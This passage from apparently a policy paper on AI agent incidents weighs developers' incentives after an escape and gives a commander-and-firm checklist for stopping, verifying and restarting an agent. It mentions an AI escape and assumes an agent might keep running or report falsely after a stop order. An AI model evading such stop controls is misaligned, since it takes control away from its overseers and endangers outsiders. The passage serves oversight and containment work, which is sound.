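A developer that pauses training bears the cost itself, while other people would suffer much of the harm from an escape. By the reasoning above, its threshold for stopping is probably too high and its threshold for restarting too low. Both firms nevertheless stopped valuable work without any published government order, which suggests they expected to bear a good part of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before a restart would add some delay, but the evaluator would not share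 the developer's interest in finishing quickly.

### A checklist for a commander and a firm

The blanks are for names and numbers that both sides agree on before the agent starts work.

Before use

1. The commander names ____ and a deputy. Either may stop the agent alone, at any hour.
2. The firm keeps an engineer on call who answers within ____ minutes and has clearance to read the agent's logs.
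3. Both sides keep one list of every account, key, sub-agent and scheduled job that the agent uses.
4. Both agree on the events that trigger a stop, and count harm to outsiders when choosing them.
5. The commander's staff have done the essential work without the agent in the past ____ days.
6. All the agents have passed a stand-down drill together. The slowest part stopped in ____ minutes, and the mission allows ____ minutes.

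During an incident

7. Each side verifies that a stop order is genuine without relying on the agent to do it.
8. Both carry out their parts of the stop in the agreed order, and first block any action that is about to cause irreversible harm.
9. Neither side reports that the agent has stopped until independent records confirm it and have shown no activity for ____ hours.
10. Both preserve the evidence until each has agreed in writing to its release.
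11. The commander warns other units that use the same model, and the firm warns its other customers.

Before a restart

12. The firm demonstrates that the repaired controls catch a replay of the incident.
13. The commander and ____, an official outside her command, approve the restart and write down the risk they accept.
14. Both repeat the drill after any change to the model, tools, permissions or delegation.

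Commander: ____ Firm: ____ Date: ____ Next drill due: ____
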